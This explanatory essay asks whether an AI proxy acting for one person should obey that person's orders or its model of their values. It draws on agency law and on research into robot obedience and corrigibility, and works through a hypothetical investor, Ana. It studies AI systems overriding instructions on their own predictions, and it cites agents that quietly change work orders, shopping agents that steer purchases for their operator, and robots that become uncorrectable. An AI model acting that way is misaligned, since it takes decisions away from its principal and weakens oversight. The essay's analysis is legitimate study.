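# Should an AI proxy follow its principal's instructions or its model of their values?

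## What an AI proxy is and what it can follow

An AI proxy is an AI system that acts on behalf of one particular person. That person is called the principal, a term from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A proxy might answer its principal's mail, negotiate the price of a secondhand bicycle, speak for them in a meeting or trade on their account, often while they are asleep or busy. A bank's customer-service chatbot is not a proxy in this sense, even if it knows a lot about the customer, because it works for the bank.

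A proxy with any freedom of action must base its decisions on what the principal tells it now, what it predicts they want, or what they laid down earlier. These usually agree, so nobody notices which one the proxy is following. They can conflict when the principal is frightened, in a hurry, or has changed, so someone has to decide beforehand which one takes priority.

Older assistants such as Siri and Alexa seldom raised the problem, because they set reminders and ran searches on command and had little to predict. In *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the term "AI delegate" for a system that can "fully represent the user" in complicated affairs and in dealings with other people or their agents. They asked 70 people how acceptable it would be for such a delegate to act for them in 32 everyday situations. On a five-point scale, the median was about 4 for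 professional and transactional matters, about 3.5 for dealings with colleagues and ordinary friends, and about 2 for family and close friends. The survey was small and the situations were hypothetical, but the results suggest that people are much more willing to delegate business than personal matters.

### Instructions and predictions

An instruction is something the principal has told the proxy to do or not to do. Some instructions concern a current task, such as booking the 9.40 to Lisbon. A standing instruction is given in advance for later occasions, such as never to book a flight before eight. When a later occasion comes, the standing instruction is from the principal's past self, meaning the same person with the knowledge, fears and plans they had when they gave it.

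The proxy also has a model of the principal, which is whatever it uses to predict what they would say, choose or value. This model can be as simple as half a page of notes. The proxy uses it to identify inferred preferences, which the principal never stated but the proxy attributes to them based on evidence. For example, if the principal took an aisle seat on their last eleven flights, the proxy can infer that they probably want one on the twelfth.

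In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey agents that run on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and adapt to individual users. They draw much the same distinction between explicit and implicit preferences, and give a practical reason why designers rely on the implicit kind. People state very few of their preferences outright, although the ones they do state are highly informative.

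The survey's notation can put a user's instructions and the agent's guesses about their preferences in the same variable. An ordinary agent follows a policy π(a | s, h), a rule for choosing an action *a* given the situation *s* and the agent's internal state *h*, which includes its memory. A personalised agent follows π(a | s, h, p), where *p* represents one user's preferences. Xu and colleagues allow *p* to come from past behaviour, feedback or explicit input, and the formula doesn't mark which parts the user stated and which the agent inferred. A designer who wants instructions to carry special weight has to build that in separately.

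### How a proxy gets its model

The quickest method is an interview. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment at Anthropic, the company's AI model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they liked to bargain. Each interview took less than ten minutes. The answers went into a system prompt, the text that a language model reads first and that sets its role. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and traded real belongings with the other agents for a week without asking its principal for approval. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some of what they followed was instructions, such as one employee's request for hard bargaining and low opening offers, or another's wish that colleagues think of him as nice. But the agents mostly had to guess whether their principals would want a particular object at a particular price.

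A proxy can also keep a memory and add to it over time. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where agents take part in political and social debates for their users. The agent interviews its user and records what it considers worth keeping in a free-text document. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open debates, joins those where it judges its memory sufficient, and writes an opinion in the user's name. The user may not know about this at the time, but can later rewrite or withdraw the opinion, or edit the memory, which changes what the agent does in every later debate. A weekly email points out the action that seems most likely to have misrepresented the user.

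A memory of this kind does not guarantee that an agent's opinions are its user's own. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a debate were to one another, on a scale where 1 means practically the same text. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory alone and 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic. The interview group had only 33 opinions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase, although nearly all of them had substantial memories of their users, and longer memories did not produce more distinctive opinions. The most likely explanation, which Low and colleagues suggest, is that the language model's own leanings on a topic fill in for missing knowledge of the user, so much of what seems to be a model of one person may be generic.

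With retrieval, the AI searches the person's original archive when a question comes up, instead of relying on a summary. Google's Personal Intelligence, introduced in January 2026, connects the Gemini assistant to a person's Gmail, photos, YouTube and search history. *Rehoboam by Accident* (Zinner, 2026) retells a demonstration by Josh Woodward, the head of the Gemini app. While Woodward was queuing at a tyre shop, Gemini read the van's number plate from a photograph and recommended all-weather tyres because the family's pictures showed road trips to Oklahoma. Gemini presented both in the same helpful tone, although the plate number was a fact anyone could check and the recommendation was based on an inference from old holidays to what the family wants now.

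Designers can also fine-tune the model, training it further on a person's own words or choices, so that the likeness is stored in the network's weights. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) reports that this is feasible for agents that stand in for individuals while a group looks for a consensus. Its test of a good representative is whether the process ends where it would have ended had the person taken part. A drawback of fine-tuning is that the principal cannot correct weights as simply as they can read a memory file and delete a wrong line.

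### Proxies in use

Several of the best-known proxies of 2026 belong to executives. Jeremy Allaire runs the cryptocurrency company Circle. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he fed an AI agent his podcast interviews and public writing, along with internal messages, at first to help with drafts. He liked the results so much that he opened the agent to his more than 1,000 employees, who can try an idea on it before they bring it to him. The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky sends people who want advice to Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin to the first interview* (Stoller, 2026) describes TwinCafe, which turns a job seeker's résumé and work samples into a digital twin that recruiters can question about, for example, a gap between jobs.

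An AI proxy does not always need to resemble the person it acts for. The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Meta was developing an animated Zuckerberg to talk with staff, and was training it on his mannerisms, his tone and his recent thinking about strategy. Zuckerberg also had a separate project, a "CEO agent" that would fetch information for him. The animated character has to sound like Zuckerberg, but the agent only has to find the information he needs.

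Most of these doubles only talk, whereas the agents in Project Deal gave away people's property. But talk can also have consequences, since an employee who gets a yes from Allaire's double may well act on it.

### Ana's shares

Ana is a hypothetical investor whose proxy can trade on her account. Five years ago she wrote it a standing instruction, "never sell in a falling market, whatever I say later". Tonight the market is crashing, and she messages "sell everything". Over those years the proxy has also built a model of Ana, which predicts that on reflection she would sell only part of her holdings.

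The proxy sells everything if it obeys tonight's message, nothing if it follows the old rule, and some if it acts on the prediction. Selling some can't serve as a compromise among the three, because it goes against both the message and the rule that Ana wrote.

Selling part would be an override, which means acting against a current instruction because the proxy's model of the principal favours something else. Refusing to sell because of the old rule would also be disobedience, but the proxy would be choosing between two of Ana's instructions and would not need a model of her character. Neither case is the same as a language model changing a clear work order on its own judgement without saying so, a behaviour that AlShikh (2026) measured in business tasks in *I Know Better Than You*.

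Suppose a friend of Ana's reads tonight's message and says Ana doesn't really mean it. The friend could be talking about what her words mean, what she wants, or whether her order should count, and it is easy to switch between these claims without noticing.

Both Ana's instruction to sell and her old rule need interpreting. "Everything" may or may not include the pension fund she never touches. When she wrote "whatever I say later", she may have meant to guard against panic, not to stop herself from changing her strategy after a month's thought. A proxy that interprets either text sensibly is still following instructions, but it can't sensibly interpret "sell everything" as "sell some".

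Ana's words are only evidence of what she wants. She may want several things at once, such as to stop feeling ill whenever she looks at the screen and to have enough to live on in old age. A prediction of what she wants also depends on whether the designer means what she would choose tonight, in her panic, or after she has slept on it. Tonight she would surely sell everything, as she has just told the proxy to do. The forecast that she would sell part is about what she would do after sleeping on it. The outcome test in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* therefore does not settle her case until someone specifies which of these choices the proxy should match. Knowing a person's tastes is not always enough either. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal the same model of snowboard he already owned.

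Authority is the standing to settle a matter for the principal, which is different from being right about what they want. Ana's sister might foresee Ana's regrets perfectly and still have no authority to sell Ana's shares. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's published rules for model behaviour. It says models should understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new rules that limits how models may act on that understanding. In the passage's example, a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the point and help the user think, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually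 decide" as a decision already made. That restriction would hold even if the prediction were correct.

In Ana's case, such a rule would stop the proxy from selling part based only on its forecast. It would not settle whether the proxy should sell everything or nothing. Ana gave both of those instructions, one now and one five years ago, so even if the proxy accepts that Ana decides, it must still choose which of the two to follow.

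The case for obeying tonight's message is that the money and the decision are Ana's, even if she will regret what she decides. The case for inferring what she wants is that an order sent during a crash expresses her aims hastily and only in part, and a proxy that knows her well can serve her better by acting on those aims than by following her exact words. The case for holding to the earlier rule is that Ana foresaw how a falling market would affect her judgement and wrote the rule while she could still think clearly.

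## Instructions and authority in the law of agency

Agents such as stockbrokers, auctioneers and chief executives act on behalf of someone else, the principal. They sometimes think the principal's orders are foolish or suspect that the principal does not mean them, and courts have long dealt with such cases. In the United States, the standard guide to what these agents may do is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, in which the American Law Institute, a private body, sets out the rules that judges have built up case by case. The Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the main provisions. The Restatement is not a statute, but courts rely on it heavily. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* credits its three successive versions with making agency law more uniform across the states.

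### The right of control

Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other person consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with it. Trustees are fiduciaries too, but a principal can give an agent orders, while beneficiaries normally can't give orders to a trustee.

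Sharing someone's goals does not make a person their agent. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the sponsors of a ballot initiative that had amended California's constitution wanted to defend the amendment in federal court after state officials declined to. The sponsors may well have wanted exactly what the voters wanted, but the Supreme Court held that they were not agents of the state or its citizens, because they owed California no fiduciary duty and neither the state nor its citizens controlled how they ran the case. By the same reasoning, software that pursued Ana's values but took no orders from her would not meet the legal definition of an agent, however well it modelled her.

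DeMott connects these requirements to an agent's power to change the principal's legal position. When a broker sells Ana's shares on her behalf, the law treats Ana as the seller, so she is bound by the price and owes any tax due. An agent is therefore an extension of the principal's legal personality, not a substitute for the principal.

### What an agent may read into an instruction

Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that "the principal wishes the agent so to act". The belief must accord with the principal's "manifestations", the words or conduct by which the principal has conveyed their will to the agent. The principal's wishes therefore count only as far as the agent can trace them to something the principal conveyed.

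Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a set of teaching materials, turns the Restatement's illustrations into a story about Paul, who engages Adam to auction his figurines. Paul never mentions bids, but Adam may accept them because an auction requires it. Paul then engages Adam to buy first editions of gaming books, and Adam may sign a purchase contract. But the seller is Paul's enemy from school, and the contract includes a clause that sends any claims over the old bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to agree to that clause, since no reasonable person would think that an instruction to buy books included giving up a right to sue over something else.

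Courts have decided real cases on the same distinction. Open Casebook takes the clause from a 2018 case in which a lawyer engaged for tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports another case from that year, in which roofers ordered and opened packs of shingles with contract terms printed on them. The court held that those terms bound the homeowners, because accepting a seller's terms is an ordinary part of buying shingles.

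Under section 2.02(2), if the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs, even if a stranger would read the word differently. Otherwise, the agent must read it as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context and the duty of loyalty. Suppose Ana has always used "everything" to mean her trading account and treats her pension fund as separate. If she says "sell everything", a proxy that has learnt this must leave the pension alone, although a stranger would take the instruction to include it. The law therefore allows a proxy to use a model of its principal to establish what an instruction means.

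An agent can't rely on a strained literal reading of its instructions either. Its fiduciary position governs how it should read both the original grant of authority and interim instructions (those given while the work is under way), according to the official comment to section 1.01, as quoted in a tutorial by the online course provider Sophia. A broker therefore can't exploit a slip in a client's hurried message any more than a slip in the contract.

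The rule on objectives is stricter. Under section 2.02(3), an agent may rely on what the principal conveyed and on the inferences that a reasonable person would draw from "the circumstances creating the agency". If Ana set up her proxy to save for old age, the proxy may rely on that purpose. Relying on a pattern it finds years later in her holiday photographs is harder to justify under this rule.

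If an instruction is still ambiguous after an honest reading, the principal bears the risk. The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) explained that if the agent reasonably interprets an instruction in a way the principal did not intend, the principal cannot shift the resulting loss to the agent.

### Where interpretation ends and disobedience begins

Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within the scope of actual authority and to comply with "all lawful instructions" about the work. DeMott calls the duty to obey a distinguishing feature of agency law, and it applies even to very senior agents. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!* (2016), a Delaware court held that a chief executive may have breached her duty to the company by not following the board's directives on hiring a second-in-command.

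An agent is no longer interpreting an instruction when its only reason for an act is that the principal should have ordered something else. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to send a document by overnight mail, who may choose the carrier. If the principal also sets a limit of $100 and a deadline of 10 a.m., the agent may pay UPS $95 even though the post office charges $75, as long as there is some reason to doubt the post office's reliability. An agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded that authority and would owe the principal the extra $50. The agent may have excellent reasons for spending $150, but no reading of "up to $100" includes that amount.

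Nineteenth-century judges took the same view. In *Fuller v. Ellis*, an 1867 Vermont case about an assistant who sold horses under special instructions, Judge Wilson said the agent's primary obligation was to follow those instructions faithfully. *Sec. 37. Duty Of Agent To Obey Instructions*, an old textbook passage from Chest of Books, gives a harsher example. An agent who ships goods by a route other than the one ordered is liable for their loss even if an act of God destroys them.

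The same textbook allows an exception for emergencies. For example, a principal who believes a bank is sound tells an agent to deposit money there, and just before making the deposit the agent discovers that the bank is about to fail. If the agent can't reach the principal, the agent must disobey. A modern textbook, Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, similarly allows an agent to do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss when something unforeseen happens and it is impracticable to find out the principal's wishes.

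The bank example depends on the principal not knowing a fact about the world and the agent being unable to pass it on. An agent who can pass it on ordinarily has a duty to do so. DeMott describes this as a duty to use reasonable effort to give the principal facts that are material to the agent's work, unless the principal has made clear that they don't want them. In practice, this is much like a duty to consult. An agent who thinks an order is a mistake should tell the principal why, and the decision stays with the principal.

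The duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. If Ana's order to sell rested on a secret tip from a friend on a company's board, a human broker who knew this would not have to obey her and could face penalties for helping. As Riedl and Desai put it, the principal's authority never supersedes the law. They expect agents built on language models to resist unlawful plans because the models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, although a determined user can look for a model without that training or try to trick a trained one. An agent who rightly refuses an unlawful order gains no new powers. The broker who refuses to sell on the tip would still have no authority to sell some other amount that Ana might lawfully have chosen.

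### Changed circumstances and revocation

Under section 3.09, an agent's authority also ends when the agent should reasonably conclude from new circumstances that "the principal no longer would assent". Suppose Ana told her proxy to buy shares in a company every month, and newspapers then reported that the company had invented its accounts. The proxy should stop buying, even if Ana has said nothing.

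Under Section 3.09, an agent's prediction of what the principal wants can only end authority, so the section does not support a proxy that takes new actions based on inferred preferences. If the agent reasonably concludes that Ana would no longer want these purchases, it loses the authority to make them. It does not gain authority to put the money into a competitor or to sell the shares she already holds. Any authority for those acts would have to come from something else that she conveyed.

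The principal can also end the agent's authority by telling the agent. Section 3.10 gives the principal this power "notwithstanding any agreement", and the agent has a matching power to resign. A client who dismisses an estate agent two months into a six-month contract may owe damages for breach, but the agent's authority still ends. DeMott adds that a principal can issue binding new instructions even when doing so breaches an earlier contract with the agent. On this account, agency law enforces "time-inconsistent preferences", meaning preferences that change over time, to a degree that other bodies of law may not.

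A principal ordinarily can't revoke a power given as security, which the holder has for their own benefit or a third person's. For example, a borrower may give a lender power over the property that secures a loan. Statutes also allow shareholders to grant an irrevocable proxy to vote their shares. Under section 3.08, a written document can keep an agent's authority alive after the principal has lost the capacity to act. These exceptions protect someone other than the principal or provide for a principal who can no longer decide, and none of them lets a competent person authorize their own agent to ignore their instructions.

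### What the rules mean for Ana

If Ana's proxy were a human broker, tonight's message would override the rule she set five years ago. With "Whatever I say later", she tried to give up her power to issue new instructions, but a principal keeps that power even if a contract explicitly says otherwise. The old rule isn't a power given as security, since it protects only Ana. Fear isn't loss of capacity either, so an order she phoned in to the exchange floor in tears would still count. Under section 3.08, loss of capacity ends an agent's authority only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable.

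The forecast that Ana would sell only part of her holdings after a night's sleep doesn't justify departing from her instruction either. The broker would have authority to sell half, because she said to sell everything, but keeping the other half would breach her instruction. The emergency exception doesn't apply, because Ana has just sent a message and the broker can reply to it. The broker also knows nothing about the bank, the market or the shares that she doesn't, and has only an opinion about how she will feel tomorrow.

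Before carrying out the order, a human broker could still clarify whether "everything" includes the pension, remind Ana of the rule she once wrote, and tell her what tax the sale would trigger. A broker who found the order unbearable could also resign, as long as they told Ana. DeMott considers abandoning a principal without notice a breach of loyalty, so the broker could not quietly leave the order unexecuted until morning.

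Ana might have done better with a differently worded rule, such as "during a crash, treat any order to sell as a draft until I repeat it the next day". Her message would then arguably not have been an instruction to sell that night, because section 2.02(2) gives effect to the meaning that the agent knows the principal attaches to her words. But she could still have written, "I know about the rule, and I am cancelling it". To bind herself more firmly, she would need something other than an agent, such as a fixed-term deposit or a trust.

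### Powers of attorney and what the agent "actually" knows

The common-law rules work best while the principal can still answer questions. People sign powers of attorney largely to prepare for a time when they can't. These documents authorise someone, usually a relative, to manage the principal's property. In many American states they follow the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute that state legislatures can adopt. In *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest*, Whitton (2013), the scholar in charge of drafting the Act, counted fourteen jurisdictions that had adopted it.

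Section 114 of the Act requires an agent to follow the principal's reasonable expectations "to the extent actually known", and to act in the principal's best interest only where the agent does not know them. The power of attorney cannot remove this duty. The official comment explains this order as a preference for substituted judgment (deciding as the person would have decided) over an outsider's view of what is good for them.

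Expectations don't have to be in writing. Whitton imagines a man, Douglas, who names his wife as his agent and his eldest son as her successor. Douglas and his wife have handled money together for years, so she knows how he would treat each of their three children, and a written list of his wishes would only restrict her. They have kept their finances from their son, so if he ever takes over, he may have the same legal duty as his mother but very little knowledge of his father's wishes to guide him.

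The Act also limits when an agent can act on knowledge of the principal's wishes. An agent can make gifts, change the beneficiary of an insurance policy or create a trust only if the document expressly grants that power. Even if Douglas's son knew that his father would have paid for a grandchild's education, a general grant of authority would not let him make the gift.

Some states have altered the wording of section 114. Nebraska drops "actually", so an agent there must follow the principal's expectations to the extent known. This leaves somewhat more room to argue that the agent should have worked out what the principal expected. Utah adds a duty to comply with the terms of the power of attorney, which makes it harder for an agent to justify departing from the document by claiming to know better.

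### Does a statistical prediction count as knowledge?

Suppose Ana has lost capacity, and a model of her gives an 85 per cent chance that she would want to keep half her shares. No court appears to have ruled on whether an agent who reads that figure "actually knows" her expectations, so the answer has to be argued from the texts.

The word "actually" in section 114 is evidence against this reading, because drafters have other phrases for information that an agent could or should have worked out. Section 8.06 of the Restatement, on the facts an agent must disclose before asking for consent, covers whatever the agent "knows, has reason to know, or should know". For guardians, Whitton and the law professor Lawrence Frolik proposed a standard based on wishes "actually known or ascertainable". Section 114 uses neither phrase. Also, the model predicts what Ana would choose, whereas the Act refers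 to what she expects of her agent. She may have expected the agent to use independent judgement or to ask her daughter.

On the other hand, people know a lot about one another by inference. Douglas's wife has no message from him about a future crisis in their daughter's life, so she extrapolates from what he said and did before, and nobody would call that guesswork. Whitton and Frolik place decision-making for others on a scale, with specific directions at the top. If there are none, the decision maker turns to the person's earlier statements, actions, values and preferences, which yield "a best estimate" of the person's decision. Only when that evidence is too thin does the decision maker weigh benefits and burdens, and a wholly generic idea of best interest comes last. If a wife's best estimate counts, it would be odd to exclude a better one because a computer produced it.

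Where the evidence comes from seems to matter more than whether the forecast uses statistics. A forecast based on Ana's own remarks and past decisions resembles the wife's knowledge of Douglas, but one based mostly on how other investors her age behave is knowledge about those investors. Low and colleagues found that different users' agents wrote similar opinions, which suggests that a user may find it hard to tell which kind of forecast they are reading. A court could reasonably ask what in Ana's life the 85 per cent is based on, and refuse to call it knowledge if nobody can show this.

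Judges have also made generic predictions. In *In re Whitbread*, an 1816 English case that Whitton cites, the court increased the allowance of an incapacitated person's niece on the premise that someone in that person's position would prefer this to the embarrassment of the niece's poverty. This was close to a guess about how people in general feel, but the court had jurisdiction over the estate and could act without knowing the individual's mind. An agent under a power of attorney has only the authority that the document and the statute give.

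The case most likely to reach a court soon is one in which a human agent consults a model and then cites its output to defend a decision. On the argument above, the output could support the agent's claim to know what Ana expected, but couldn't establish it alone. While Ana remains competent, this doesn't affect her order to sell, because the agent can read her expectations in tonight's message. A lawyer could reply that section 114 protects only "reasonable" expectations and that hers are not. Whitton lists the meaning of that phrase among the questions the statute leaves to agents. But if every frightened order counted as unreasonable, agents could overrule competent principals, which the common law does not allow.

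### Can software owe these duties?

So far this section has treated Ana's proxy like a human broker, but Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus that an AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense. An official comment in the Restatement, dating from 2006, classes computer programs as tools, or "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", but only "at present". Kolt reads that qualification as leaving room for a different rule if the technology advances.

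Scholars disagreed about whether agency law should apply to computer systems before language models existed. John Fischer argued in 1997 that where people use a computer as they would use a human agent, the law should treat it as one. Anthony Bellia replied in 2001 that the resulting relationship would be unrecognisable as agency. Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed a sliding scale on which the case for agency law strengthens as the system becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman thinks agency law stops being useful as autonomy increases, because it presumes that the AI system itself can bear responsibility. Kolt leaves the dispute open and uses agency law as an "analytic lens" for finding problems. One of Kolt's examples is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, which doesn't specify what methods are acceptable or when the agent should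 come back and ask.

The argument against applying the duties directly to software is that it lacks what they presuppose. Section 1.01 requires the agent's consent, and Riedl and Desai point out that a program does not agree to be under anyone's control. A human agent reads instructions carefully partly because a careless reading may be expensive, but a court cannot make software pay damages, and criminal penalties do not affect it. Kolt doubts that financial rewards would change how an AI agent pursues its goals, or that people could monitor one working at great speed.

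These gaps weaken the case for obedience less than the case for freedom to interpret. An agent owes obedience because the principal bears the consequences of what the agent does, and Ana bears them even when her agent is a program. The law can give human agents some latitude because they are held responsible for using it unreasonably. If the proxy cannot be held responsible for anything, that is a reason to give it less latitude than a human broker, or to hold somebody else responsible in its place.

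Loyalty raises a different difficulty, because a company usually runs the proxy on the principal's behalf. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent whose user wants an item for under $500. It finds the item at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the user's instruction. A human agent who did this would still breach the duty of loyalty unless the principal had consented after learning all the material facts, and a hidden line in a system prompt does not disclose those facts to the user. In another example, the agent passes over the cheaper seller because of values it acquired in training, such as concern for animals. No company profits from that purchase, but the principal still pays more because of a preference they never expressed.

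Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, conclude that engineers should treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to achieve, and use technical means to meet it. Many of the controls they have in mind are in the interfaces through which an agent reaches banks and shops. A human agent who overspends may have to pay later, but a payment system can refuse the transaction at once. These controls work well for limits that someone can write down, such as a credit limit or a list of permitted accounts. They would do little for Ana, since the exchange would treat an order to sell half her shares as valid.

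It is also unclear who would pay if her proxy sold half and the market kept falling. The software has no money, and if it is legally Ana's tool, the trades are hers. Riedl and Desai treat the liability of companies that train and deploy disloyal agents as unresolved. For ordinary purchases, they put some trust in chargebacks, which let a card company reverse a payment the agent had no authority to make, but a chargeback could not undo the proxy's failure to sell the other half before the price fell.

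## When inferring preferences beats obeying orders

A human broker who keeps half of Ana's shares after she orders a full sale has breached a duty, even if she would have thanked the broker a week later. But an obedient agent also carries out orders that its principal gives by mistake. Machine learning researchers have tried to work out what determines how much harm this does. They treat an order as evidence of what a person wants, and compare an agent that always obeys with one that weighs the evidence and sometimes does something else. The second agent does at least as well on average if its model of the person is correct, but it can do worse if the model is faulty.

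### Learning what someone wants from what they do

Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number that scores each outcome. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and works back to the reward they seem to be pursuing. If Ana held her shares through three earlier dips, the method might infer that she cares about long-term growth. This inference assumes that she acted more or less sensibly. Even then, other explanations would fit the same behaviour, such as a strong dislike of paperwork.

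*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from two problems with inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might end up wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by making the person's reward the robot's goal. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. A good teacher would take extra time to show both.

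They therefore described the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a set of numbers, θ (theta), that describe what the human cares about. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human.

One of their examples shows why a human should sometimes act differently when a robot is watching. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.55 to her and a staple 0.45. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.1. If the robot saw that choice and had no prior belief about which she prefers, it would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 49.5. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.1, but the robot can infer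 that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

For years researchers could solve such games only in very simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended them to building houses in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than 10^400 possible goals. Its assistant could infer the structure of a roof from what the human had built so far and then finish the roof.

### Orders from someone who makes mistakes

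Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, applied the same approach to orders. In each round of their model, the human orders an action and the robot chooses what to do. It can't ask a question or wait. Each action has features, which in Ana's case might include expected return, risk and cash in hand tonight. The action's worth to her is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight she gives it. The robot has to learn these weights, θ, from her orders.

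The human in the model is "noisily rational", which means that she usually orders what is best for her but sometimes slips:

P(order *a*) ∝ exp(Q(*a*)/β)

Here Q(*a*) is the worth of action *a* to her, and β sets how noisy she is. When β is close to zero she always orders the best action, and when it is very large she orders at random. In between, she makes expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. (Many other papers use β for the reciprocal, so a high β there means a more rational person.)

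Milli and colleagues then defined obedience as the probability that the robot does what the human ordered, and the autonomy advantage as the extra reward the robot earns, on average, compared with carrying out the order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey to earn more.

The ideal robot updates its probabilities for θ by Bayes' rule after each order, then takes the action with the highest expected worth. It can't do worse in expectation than an obedient robot, because obeying is always one of the actions it compares. This guarantee holds only on average, so the robot will sometimes override a correct order. It also assumes that the robot started with accurate probabilities and correctly models how the human makes mistakes.

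### How sure the proxy has to be

Suppose Ana can only hold or sell everything, and she is either a saver, for whom holding is worth 2 and selling 0, or someone who needs cash, for whom holding is worth 0 and selling 2. If β is 1, the formula implies that she orders "sell" 88% of the time if she needs cash and 12% of the time, by mistake, if she is a saver. The order is therefore about 7.4 times as likely to come from an Ana who needs cash.

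When Ana orders it to sell, the proxy divides its prior odds that she is a saver by 7.4. If it was 90% sure beforehand, the odds fall from 9 to about 1.2, or a probability of 55%. Selling looks slightly worse than holding, so the proxy overrides her. If it was 80% sure, it ends at 35% and obeys. It overrides her only when its prior is above 88%. With β at 2, Ana makes more mistakes, so each order is weaker evidence and the threshold falls to 73%.

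| Proxy's prior that Ana is a saver | After "sell", β = 1 | After "sell", β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24%, obeys | 46%, obeys |
| 80% | 35%, obeys | 60%, overrides |
| 90% | 55%, overrides | 77%, overrides |

The average gain from overriding is only 0.04 here. With a prior of 90% and β at 1, the proxy holds regardless of what Ana orders, so it earns 2 in nine cases out of ten, an average of 1.80. An obedient proxy earns 2 whenever she orders correctly, an average of 1.76. But overriding leaves Ana worse off if she needs cash, which the obedient proxy would get her 88% of the time and the overriding proxy never would. If a sale were worth 5 to her in that situation, because the rent is due, the threshold for overriding would rise to about 95%.

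Ana could send the order again. In this model mistakes are independent, so a second "sell" would lower the proxy's estimate from 55% to 14%, and it would obey. But if she is panicking, the same fear produces both messages, and the second is much weaker evidence than the formula implies. The formula also implies that she is more careful when more is at stake. Doubling the worth of the right choice from 2 to 4 would raise the threshold from 88% to 98%. But a market crash both raises the stakes and frightens her, so β might rise as well.

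A robot can also become impossible for the human to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. The human's best move for the shape she wants also fits the other shape. If the robot gives her shape a probability *b*, that move raises that probability only to 2*b*/(1 + *b*), for example from 30% to 46%. A robot that is more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore build it whatever she does, and assuming she is more rational doesn't help.

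They solve this by having the robot read her move as a deliberate signal. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have made a move that fits only that one, so the robot can learn from the fact that she didn't. Earlier critics worried that this reading goes wrong when people are not trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still makes the robot more responsive to what the human does. The reading suits orders well, since people nearly always give them to be understood. If Ana writes "I know you think I'm panicking, sell anyway", the noise formula gives that message the same weight as a bare "sell".

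### Why full obedience requires a perfect human

If Ana never made mistakes, each order would identify her best option, and the ideal robot would follow all of them. Milli and colleagues also prove the converse, that the ideal robot is fully obedient only if the human is perfectly rational. This half of the theorem depends on many rounds. With a single order, the ideal robot may well obey someone fallible, as the proxy does at 80%. Over many rounds it learns θ and eventually follows only the orders that are best for Ana.

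People who make more mistakes eventually have more to gain from such a robot, but they have to wait longer because their orders are poorer evidence of their preferences. The paper's simulations show both effects. The need for evidence limits which decisions a proxy could reasonably take over. A person who flies every week gives hundreds of orders about seats and departure times, so a proxy could learn to recognise an occasional mistake. Ana may live through only three or four market crashes. In this one, her proxy would have hardly any evidence of how she values things during a crash and would have to extrapolate from calmer years.

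### When the model leaves something out

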